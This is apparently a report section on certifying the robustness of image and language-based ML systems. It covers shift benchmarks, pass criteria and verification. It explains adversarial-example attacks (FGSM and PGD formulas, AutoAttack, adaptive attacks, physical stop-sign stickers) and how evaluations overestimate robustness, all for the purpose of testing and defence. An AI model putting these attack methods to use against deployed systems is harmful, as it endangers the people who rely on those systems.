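CLIP, a type of network trained on web images and their captions, later seemed to have far more effective robustness than anything before it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, traced much of this gain to the choice of ordinary test set. Networks trained on captioned Flickr photos looked more robust than networks trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the order reversed when the Flickr photos were used instead. A network scores lower on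 an ordinary test set that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its expected score on shifted data and makes it look robust. The differences mostly shrank with a single baseline that used both test sets. Effective robustness therefore depends on a reference group of networks and on a test set, and a provider could choose either to suit its product.

Newer work mostly supports Taori and colleagues, with some qualifications. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict them in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both simulated damage and real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. They found a correlation of 0.759 between the average scores on the two and concluded that simulated damage is a reliable proxy. However, they compared raw scores, so part of the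 agreement probably comes from better networks doing better on both.

The results for single conditions matter more to a certifier, and they vary widely. Performance in simulated snow correlated strongly with performance in real snow (0.867). Simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), and simulated brightness changes predicted performance at night even less well (0.270). Simulated frost was a better guide to real fog (0.680) than simulated fog was. A provider whose intended domain includes fog or night driving would therefore need real photographs. Even a high correlation shows only that the same networks do well on both tests, not that a network which loses 4 points in simulated snow will lose 4 points in real snow.

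Two other studies had similar results. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a version of CLIP designed for robustness scored lower than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), training methods ranked differently on natural shifts than on ImageNet-C, but this evidence is weak because the study had only one trained network for each of two methods.

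ImageNet-C is also dated, because today's large image networks learn from billions of web pictures, many of which are already blurred, noisy or compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good score may therefore show only that a network has seen such damage before. They built six stranger distortions, such as replacing small tiles of a photograph with other pictures of similar colour, and tested 58 networks. The networks' scores were close together on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new set. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best networks matched or beat the best participants.

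This objection matters less for certification than for research. If a product has to handle blurred images, it doesn't matter whether the network learned to do so in training, provided that the test photographs are new to it. But a good ImageNet-C score is no longer evidence that the network will handle changes nobody listed. The distortions of Li and colleagues may help test for that, but no product's intended domain contains them, so a pass mark on them would be hard to justify.

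Artificial damage may be most useful for deciding which real tests to run. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, applied 18 artificial corruptions to images and ranked the images by how much confidence each of 44 networks kept in the right answer. They then compared the ranking with the networks' results on photographs of the same images, shown on a screen or printed on paper. Under mild conditions, the fifth of the images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. A random fifth would have contained 20%, and ranking by the network's confidence in the undamaged image found 58% and 36%. Under the harshest printing conditions, the ranking was almost no better than chance. An assessor who can run only a few hundred physical tests could use this method to choose them, but the experiment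 covered only re-photographed images, and results may differ for a new hospital or group of patients.

### Why a drop alone is a poor criterion

Suppose a provider applies the performance-drop rule in ISO's draft with a limit of 5 points. Network A's accuracy falls from 95% to 88% on changed data, and network B's falls from 80% to 76%. B passes and A fails, although A is more accurate on both the original and the changed data. A buyer who chose B because it passed would get errors on 24% of the changed data instead of 12%.

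Real models show the same pattern. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 kinds and levels of image damage. On a set of hard exam-style questions, InternVL3.5-14B scored 42.0% on undamaged images and lost 9.6 points in its worst setting. Molmo2-8B scored 31.2% and lost at most 5.6. With a limit of 6 points, only Molmo2-8B would pass, yet InternVL3.5-14B scored 32.4% at its worst, about what Molmo2-8B scored at its best. (With 532 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.)

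In the same study, Molmo2-8B still scored 23.8% without any image, presumably from the wording of the questions and from guessing. Seeing the picture added only 7.4 points, compared with 15.1 for InternVL3.5-14B. This may be why Molmo2-8B lost little when the picture was bad. A limit on the drop in score can thus favour a model that makes little use of its input.

Effective robustness doesn't solve this problem. The line from Recht and colleagues predicts scores on changed data of about 85% for A and 69% for B. A beats its prediction by 3 points and B by 7. Taori and colleagues use a similar pair of networks to argue that the one with the smaller drop should be called more robust. That makes sense for finding out which training methods make networks more robust, but a certifier has to decide whether a product is good enough to sell, and for that the number of mistakes matters more.

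A drop limit also gives providers a bad incentive. If A scored 92% instead of 95% on ordinary data, and still 88% on changed data, it would pass. Its provider could lower the ordinary score by making the network worse or by choosing harder images for the ordinary test.

The drop still carries information. A's error rate rises from 5% to 12%, so a hospital that had planned its staffing around the ordinary rate would have more than twice as many mistakes to catch. The obvious remedy is a floor, a minimum score on the changed data. With an illustrative floor of 85%, the possible rules give different verdicts:

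| Rule | Network A (95% → 88%) | Network B (80% → 76%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop below 5 points | Fails | Passes |
| At least 85% on changed data | Passes | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

If a standard adds a minimum score to the drop limit, B no longer passes, but A still fails. To approve A, the better network, a standard would have to base approval on the minimum score alone and require the provider to explain a large drop and disclose it to users.

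A model can meet a minimum average accuracy and still do badly on one group. The comment filter in the *WILDS* table averaged 92.2% accuracy, well above a minimum of 85%, but only 56% on its worst group. Scoring a model by its worst group applies the minimum to every group. The evaluator has to name the groups before the test and have enough examples of each, because the lowest score among many small groups may be low by chance. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues use the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of the worst one, which is sensible when there are thousands of reviewers with only a few examples each.

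Averaging over severity causes a similar problem. A network with a 20% error rate at all five levels has the same average as one with 10% at four levels and 60% at the strongest, but only the first is usable in a heavy storm. Separate scores for each level would show the difference. Evaluators also can't test only the damage that looks worst. On a set of general questions about images, Saxena and colleagues found that severe darkening lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest level of glass blur, which people barely notice, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 strongest corruptions did. A minimum score therefore has to apply to each kind of damage and each level within the intended domain.

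Many answers can change even when accuracy drops only slightly. Wei and colleagues explain that the drop in accuracy equals the share of inputs that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. If 8 patients in 100 lose a correct diagnosis and 5 others gain one, accuracy drops by only 3 points. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild damage to the inputs sometimes even raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. An evaluator can count the harmful changes directly only when each input has both an original and an altered version, which is not the case when a model moves to a new hospital.

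Many products also pass uncertain cases to a person, and accuracy doesn't measure how that person's workload changes. Wei and colleagues set each network's confidence threshold so that it accepted about 80% of ordinary images. The networks accepted only 53% of the screen photographs, and about one in ten of the accepted answers was wrong. They accepted 19% of the prints. An operator who expected to review one case in five would have to review almost half of the screen photographs and four in five of the prints. If a provider relies on human review as its fail-safe plan, a robustness test should therefore report both how many cases reach reviewers under changed conditions and the error rate among the rest.

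### Rewording tests for language models

Evaluators alter text by changing its wording, since words cannot be slightly blurred as pixels can. The CheckList method includes tests that add typing errors or web addresses, which should leave the output unchanged, and tests that make changes expected to move the output in a known direction. In ISO's example of the second kind, the evaluator adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a sentiment classifier does not become noticeably less confident that the text is positive. The second kind is important because a program that gives every text the same score would pass every test for unchanged output.

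CV screening is a good case for both kinds of test because applicants describe the same experience in many ways. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how systems built on large language models (LLMs) typically work. The system extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts it into numerical form, scores the match and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then chooses from the shortlist. A CV's layout can cause a text extraction error, while a synonym is more likely to affect the score. Tests of the whole system show whether these differences in layout and wording affect applicants, and tests of each stage help the provider find the cause.

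An evaluator could reorder the sections of a CV, change its layout or replace "managed a team" with "led a team", and the score should hardly change. Removing a qualification that the job requires should lower it. Somebody has to check the altered texts for unintended changes. Swapping neighbouring characters is a harmless typing error in most words but can turn 2019 into 2091, and an LLM that writes the rewordings may add or drop a skill.

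The choice of metric matters at least as much as the choice of changes. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the system shortlists 10, and the evaluator rewords one CV at a time while leaving the others unchanged. Three shortlisted applicants lose their places when their CVs are reworded, and one other applicant gains a place. The result changes for 4 of the 200 applicants, or 2%, but 3 of the 10 shortlisted applicants, or 30%, lose their places. A provider could report either figure as its failure rate, though the second seems much closer to what the AI Act is meant to protect.

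Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into guiding questions for providers, and they leave quantitative evaluation to future work. They also note that a provider who builds a recruitment system on another company's LLM is responsible for the system's compliance, even though the provider may know little about how the LLM was made. Rewording tests suit such a provider because they only require sending texts to the system and reading the scores.

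Artificial rewordings have the same weakness as artificial fog, since real applicants may write in ways that no evaluator thought of. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a method closer to that of *WILDS*. It divides real user prompts into 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, then compares 81 models tuned on the familiar prompts with models tuned on the unfamiliar ones, which allows for some prompts being harder. For recruitment, a provider could do something similar with CVs from a new country or profession, provided that recruiters had already judged enough of them to establish the right scores.

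## Tests by deliberate attack

Fog and typing errors happen by accident, but an adversarial example comes from an attacker who searches for a slight change that makes a system fail. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report three scores for the same ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures, 73.46% of pictures with noise, blur, fog and similar damage, and 0.00% when an attacker may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range. A network can therefore cope fairly well with accidental damage and still have no resistance to attack.

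### What an attacker may change

A score under attack means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the system.

For images, researchers usually let the attacker change every pixel but limit the distance between the original and the altered picture. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L-infinity limit caps the change to any single value. Under the common limit of 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) at once. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. With the common limit of 0.5, on a scale where 255 counts as 1, the attacker may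 change one value by 127 steps or all 3,072 values by about 2 steps each.

In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the label that the network gives to picture *x*, *y* the right label, *d* the distance and *ε* the limit. An altered picture *z* is an adversarial example if

*f*(*z*) ≠ *y* and *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *ε*.

A white-box attacker knows the network's design, its weights (the numbers learned in training) and every other detail. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Certifiers have good reason to assume white-box knowledge even if the provider keeps the weights secret, because a pass that depends on secrecy is no longer valid if the weights leak.

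### FGSM, PGD and robust accuracy

Most attacks use the same mathematics as training. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*) is a number that grows as the network's output for a picture *x* moves away from the right answer *y*. Its gradient ∇*L* shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. Developers train a network by changing its weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

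The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, moving every value up or down by the full limit:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Proj returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a value of 120 can go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. If another step takes it to 130, Proj returns it to 128. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM because the best direction changes as the picture changes.

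Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still handles correctly after a stated attack within a stated limit. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and PGD finds alterations that make it mislabel 400 of those. Its robust accuracy under PGD is 50%. The 400 failures are proven, but a better attack might defeat some of the remaining 500, so the true figure is 50% or lower. Certified accuracy can instead be lower than the true figure, because it counts only the inputs with a proof that no permitted change alters the output.

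Occasionally a network has both an upper bound on its robust accuracy, from attacks, and a lower bound, from a proof. For a network that reads handwritten digits, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a robust accuracy of 93.96% under attack, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The true figure lies between the two. Without a proof, an evaluator has only the upper bound and can't tell how far it is above the true figure.

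### A record of overestimates

Published figures for robust accuracy have often fallen sharply when other researchers tested them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that two researchers evaded ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples, and that a later re-test found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Such defences deprive the attacker of a usable gradient without making the network much harder to fool.

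Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to catch these cases without any tuning by the evaluator. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and one (Square Attack) that uses random search and no gradients. A picture counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds on it.

They ran it on 49 networks from recent research, using the originals where they could get them and otherwise retraining from the published code. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the builders had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. The builders of the remaining network had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and their figure was within 0.03 points of the new result. Several teams did not reply or could not supply a network, so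 the overestimates among untested defences may well be larger.

The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks, by the team that built them, at a limit of 8/255 or just under.

| Built by | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy as published | After one PGD-type attack | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 40.22% |
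| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |

Judged by the single attack, the network by Pang and colleagues is the best of the five. Under AutoAttack it gets every picture wrong.

One cause of such errors is rounding. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right label. If the network's internal scores are very large, *p* can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on the network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided all its scores by the same constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, and the PGD result became much more accurate. A network can therefore look robust under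 PGD just because of the scale of its scores. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions avoids the problem by using a loss that does not depend on the scale.

A defence that withstands a fixed set of attacks may still have a weakness that none of them exploits. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and are restricted only by the threat model. By 2020 nearly all teams were reporting such attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences from three leading conferences and circumvented them all, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline network.

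The original teams had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Xiao and colleagues, for example, replaced a standard part of the network with a rule that keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then make the output jump, so the gradient becomes useless for guiding an attack. Square Attack needs no gradient, and in Croce and Hein's test it cut this network's accuracy to 20.44% by itself.

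Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show that every defence fails. Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked pictures, has held up under repeated testing, and the network by Madry and colleagues in the table is an early example. The better lesson is that builders may not test their own defences thoroughly. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were simpler than those of the original teams and used only known techniques, so the builders could have found them. A builder has little reason to keep looking once the defence seems to work, and neither does a provider who wants to sell a product.

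### How robust the best networks are

In May 2026 the leading networks in RobustBench had these scores:

| Pictures | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

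Progress has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 figure for the 8/255 limit was 65.87% in late 2020, and the current leader dates from 2024.

The ranking also shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on CIFAR-10. RobustBench now lists it second with 73.10%, after an attack adapted to the extra operation. Its CIFAR-100 score likewise fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, again moving it from first place to second. Errors of 2 or 3 points are small compared with those of 2020, but they can still make a network pass a test it should fail.

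Training a network to resist attack can also make it less robust to ordinary conditions. In an example by Croce and colleagues, a standard network scored 74.4% on 1,000 pictures in the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all kinds of damage. Still, a provider who trains a camera system to satisfy the AI Act's paragraph on attacks could make it perform worse in the weather that the paragraph on robustness covers. A certifier therefore needs to test the same version of the network for both.

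A perfect score may be impossible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the network that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking. From hundreds of training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much data and computing power developers used. They then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 pictures on which AutoAttack had defeated their network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

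By this rule 727 of the pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object, and others clearly showed an object of a different class, so the network's answer was arguably right even though it was counted as wrong. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The match is suggestive, but it depends on that assumption and on the judgement of three people from the research team. Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are also hard to recognise even without an attack.

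A limit such as 8/255 therefore does not guarantee that the right answer has stayed the same. If a certifier required a score of 95% on this test, probably no network would pass. Someone other than the provider should check that the altered inputs still deserve their labels, because the provider would gain almost 6 points from the exclusions here.

### Whether small pixel changes are a realistic threat

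Researchers like pixel limits because they are easy to state and compute, but they are an odd description of real attackers. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 8 steps, though nobody would notice. An attacker also has no reason to respect the limit unless a person will look at the picture. Croce and colleagues justify the continued study of pixel limits with a list of applications that includes security, but most are in research, such as adapting networks to new tasks.

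How realistic the threat is depends on who controls the input. Someone who uploads a photograph to an online identity check controls every value in the file, so pixel-level attacks are realistic there. An attacker must first get into a hospital's systems to alter a stored X-ray, and could then do more damage by swapping the whole image or editing the report. Tiny changes would mainly help someone who already has access and needs the image to look unaltered to a radiologist, such as a clinic that profits from a particular diagnosis.

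An outsider attacking a system that uses a camera can usually alter only the object being filmed. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network they attacked misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in all the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. An attacker can therefore fool a network without access to the image file. But the researchers knew the details of the network, which was a research classifier and not the system in a car on the market. A car may also use maps, several frames or other sensors, so the experiment can't show how often a whole vehicle would have failed to stop.

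A sticker changes a small area by a large amount, which an L-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids, so robust accuracy within that limit does not show that a network can withstand stickers. *Laundering AI Authority* notes that adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another. A certifier testing a road-sign reader would learn more from photographs of altered signs at various distances and angles, much as laboratories already test face recognition with fake faces. Pixel-level tests are better suited to products that accept files from strangers. For other products they may still serve as a warning, since a network that fails at 1/255 probably relies on details that no person would use.

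### What a standard could require

ISO's draft of Part 3 covers the measurement of adversarial robustness in two sentences at the end. Evaluators can compute the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", and can produce the perturbation with methods such as FGSM, PGD and certain interpretability techniques, which study a network's inner workings. The draft does not require a particular number of steps, a second attack, an adaptive attack or a statement of what the attacker knows.

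The network by Pang and colleagues scores 93.52% on ordinary pictures and 89.48% after one PGD-type attack. A provider who had set the limit on the performance drop at 5 points could report a drop of about 4 and call the network robust, although AutoAttack defeats it on every picture. ISO's rule that the provider must fix the threshold beforehand wouldn't prevent this, because the error is in the measurement.

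PGD is reliable on some networks. Bartoldson and colleagues report that on adversarially trained networks, a 40-step PGD attack gives figures only about 1 point above AutoAttack's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image networks, relied mainly on FGSM and PGD. Its conclusions differed from AutoAttack's for only two training set-ups, and neither difference was statistically significant. But a certifier can't know in advance whether PGD will work on a given product.

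The European draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, may be stricter. Its contents list has headings for the choice of relevant attacks, test design, the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria. But the acceptance criteria share a single page with several other headings, so they are unlikely to include limits for particular kinds of product.

A better standard would start with a fixed set of strong attacks. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum for any new defence, and an assessor can run it without choosing any settings. However, *Beyond Accuracy* cites work which found that AutoAttack alters images so much that the changes are easy to detect, and that its results depend on image resolution. A committee would therefore need to check it on large medical scans, for example, before adopting it for them. Testing at several limits would also help. *Salient Information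 Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which shows whether a network's performance declines gradually or collapses just beyond the limit its provider chose.

Measured robustness also depends on the test images. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports a significant gap between networks' robustness on the usual ImageNet test set and on a million other images.

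Next, someone other than the provider should carry out an adaptive attack, especially if the product has unusual components. RobustBench accepts only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often just hinder the attack without making the network more robust. A certifier can't reject a product for breaking them, so it has to test the product another way. The maintainers of RobustBench object that adaptive attacks are time-consuming and "cannot be standardized", and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that they could not be automated. Two assessors might design different attacks and get different results. But the attacker can save the altered inputs, and anyone with access to the network can confirm in minutes that they defeat it, so the provider would have little ground for disputing the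 failure.

The report should also state how much computation the attack used, because a provider could otherwise stop the attack early. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack programs, allows each program 2,000 queries (calls to the network). Stating the budget is not enough, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stalls after a few steps, and further steps then add computation without making the attack stronger. The assessor could ask for a second run with twice the budget and accept the result only if robust accuracy hardly changes.

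Finally, the list of attacks needs a revision date. AutoAttack is still reliable for adversarially trained networks, since a newer attack lowered the leading CIFAR-100 score by only 0.01 points. It was less reliable against MeanSparse, and new defences will expose other gaps. Since the quality-management standard took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation, a committee could put the attacks in an annex that expires after, say, two years unless the committee renews it.

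## Proofs that an output cannot change

When an attack on a network fails, a better attack might still succeed. Formal verification can rule that out. The provider states a region of inputs, such as every picture within 8/255 of one photograph, and a requirement on the output, such as keeping the label "ship". A program called a verifier tries to prove that the requirement holds for every input in the region. There are far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges and formulas.

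It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Proved**: no input in the region breaks the requirement.
- **Refuted**: the verifier has found an input that breaks it, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.
- **Unknown**: the method was too coarse, or time ran out.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false requirement. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "refuted". Incomplete verifiers are usually faster, but may return "unknown" for a true requirement. Certifiers need soundness more than completeness, because a false "proved" can lead them to certify a network that doesn't meet the requirement, while an "unknown" only denies certification to one that does. They should also count "unknown" as a failure, since a provider could otherwise benefit from a network that is too complicated to verify.

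### A network small enough to check by hand

Neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the sum. A common one is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. A unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. Here is a network with two inputs and two units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

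*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.3

Suppose that the test input is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, that each may change by up to 0.1, and that *y* must stay above 0.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ do too. The lower bound on *y* is then 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. This range includes negative values, so the verdict is "unknown".

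The requirement is in fact true. Interval arithmetic combined the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, which can't occur together, because the first needs *x*₁ = 0.9 and the second needs *x*₁ = 1.1. A better method keeps formulas instead of ranges. Both units are always active here, so

*y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2*x*₂.

The first input cancels out, *y* lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the verdict is "proved".

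A unit that may be active or inactive within the region has no single formula, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines, called linear bounds. Suppose *x*₁ now runs from 0 to 0.2 and the constant at the end is 0.21 instead of 0.3. Each unit then receives a sum *z* between −0.1 and 0.3, and

*a*·*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ 0.75*z* + 0.075,

where *a* can be any number from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for *h*₁ and the upper line for *h*₂ gives a guaranteed minimum for *y*. With *a* = 0 that minimum is −0.09, with *a* = 1 it is −0.04, and the best choice, *a* = 0.75, gives −0.015. The verdict is still "unknown".

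Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If the second unit is inactive, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at least 0.21. If it is active, *h*₂ equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, and since *h*₁ is at least *x*₁ − *x*₂, *y* is at least 0.21 − 2*x*₂, which is never below 0.01. Both cases satisfy the requirement, so it holds throughout the region.

Larger networks need many more splits. If 300 units could each be active or inactive, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers therefore try to split as few units as possible. The Reluplex program extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. It temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output, repairs it, and splits the unit only after five repairs.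 Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the state of all the others.

The strongest verifier today, alpha-beta-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. Its "alpha" part searches for the best slopes, like the 0.75 above, and its "beta" part tightens the bounds by using the condition that defines each case, such as *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0.

### The collision-avoidance study

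Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. An earlier version used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, whose size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

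The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. For example, a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, and it should advise a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. These properties cover whole classes of encounters, unlike a proof about one photograph and its near copies. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a failure in a case that wasn't simulated.

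The study reports 171 checks, each of one property on one network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total, and one of them took 50 hours.

Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned the property that "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. In the remaining refutation, a network contradicted the original table, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it. Their explanation for the 35 is plausible, but when a provider withdraws a requirement that its product has just failed, the certifier should have someone else review the decision.

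Katz and colleagues also checked how far the inputs could move from each of five points before the advice changed. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds for a change of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. For another, the advice was stable up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05. A provider can therefore make a proof faster and more likely to succeed by choosing a smaller region, so a certifier has to fix the region's size in advance.

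Verifiers have become much faster since then. In 2026, three of them decided all 186 checks in a competition version of the ACAS Xu problem, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each check has a time limit, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns.

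In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition by deciding 2,575 checks in the main track, proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026, deciding 3,164 of 3,373 checks, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The totals aren't directly comparable because the main track grew from 16 groups of problems to 24.

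The 94% needs some care too. Almost a third of the checks came from one easy group, in which a tiny network classifies sentences. Without that group the share is 91%. Proposers of some other groups had removed the easy cases beforehand, so the share doesn't show how often a verifier would succeed on a provider's ordinary test set. The winner's results on seven groups show how much they vary:

| Network's task | Learned weights | Time limit per check | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
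|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Read traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
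| Sort photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every check on the largest network, though some of those checks allowed only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the checks undecided on the transformers, which have about 70,000 weights but use more complicated operations than ReLU. Large language models are also built on transformers and have billions of weights, so a proof about a complete CV-screening system that uses one is a long way off.

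A high share of decided checks doesn't mean that the networks are robust, either. On the traffic-sign networks, the winner decided 80% of the checks, all by refuting robustness. A certifier should therefore ask for the number of proofs rather than the number of decided checks.

The competition results also show roughly how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, an entry that first attacks the network and then calculates linear bounds without splitting cases, proved 544 checks, against 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. A provider who relies on a simple, fast verifier will therefore get many more "unknown" verdicts than one who uses the best available.

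### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

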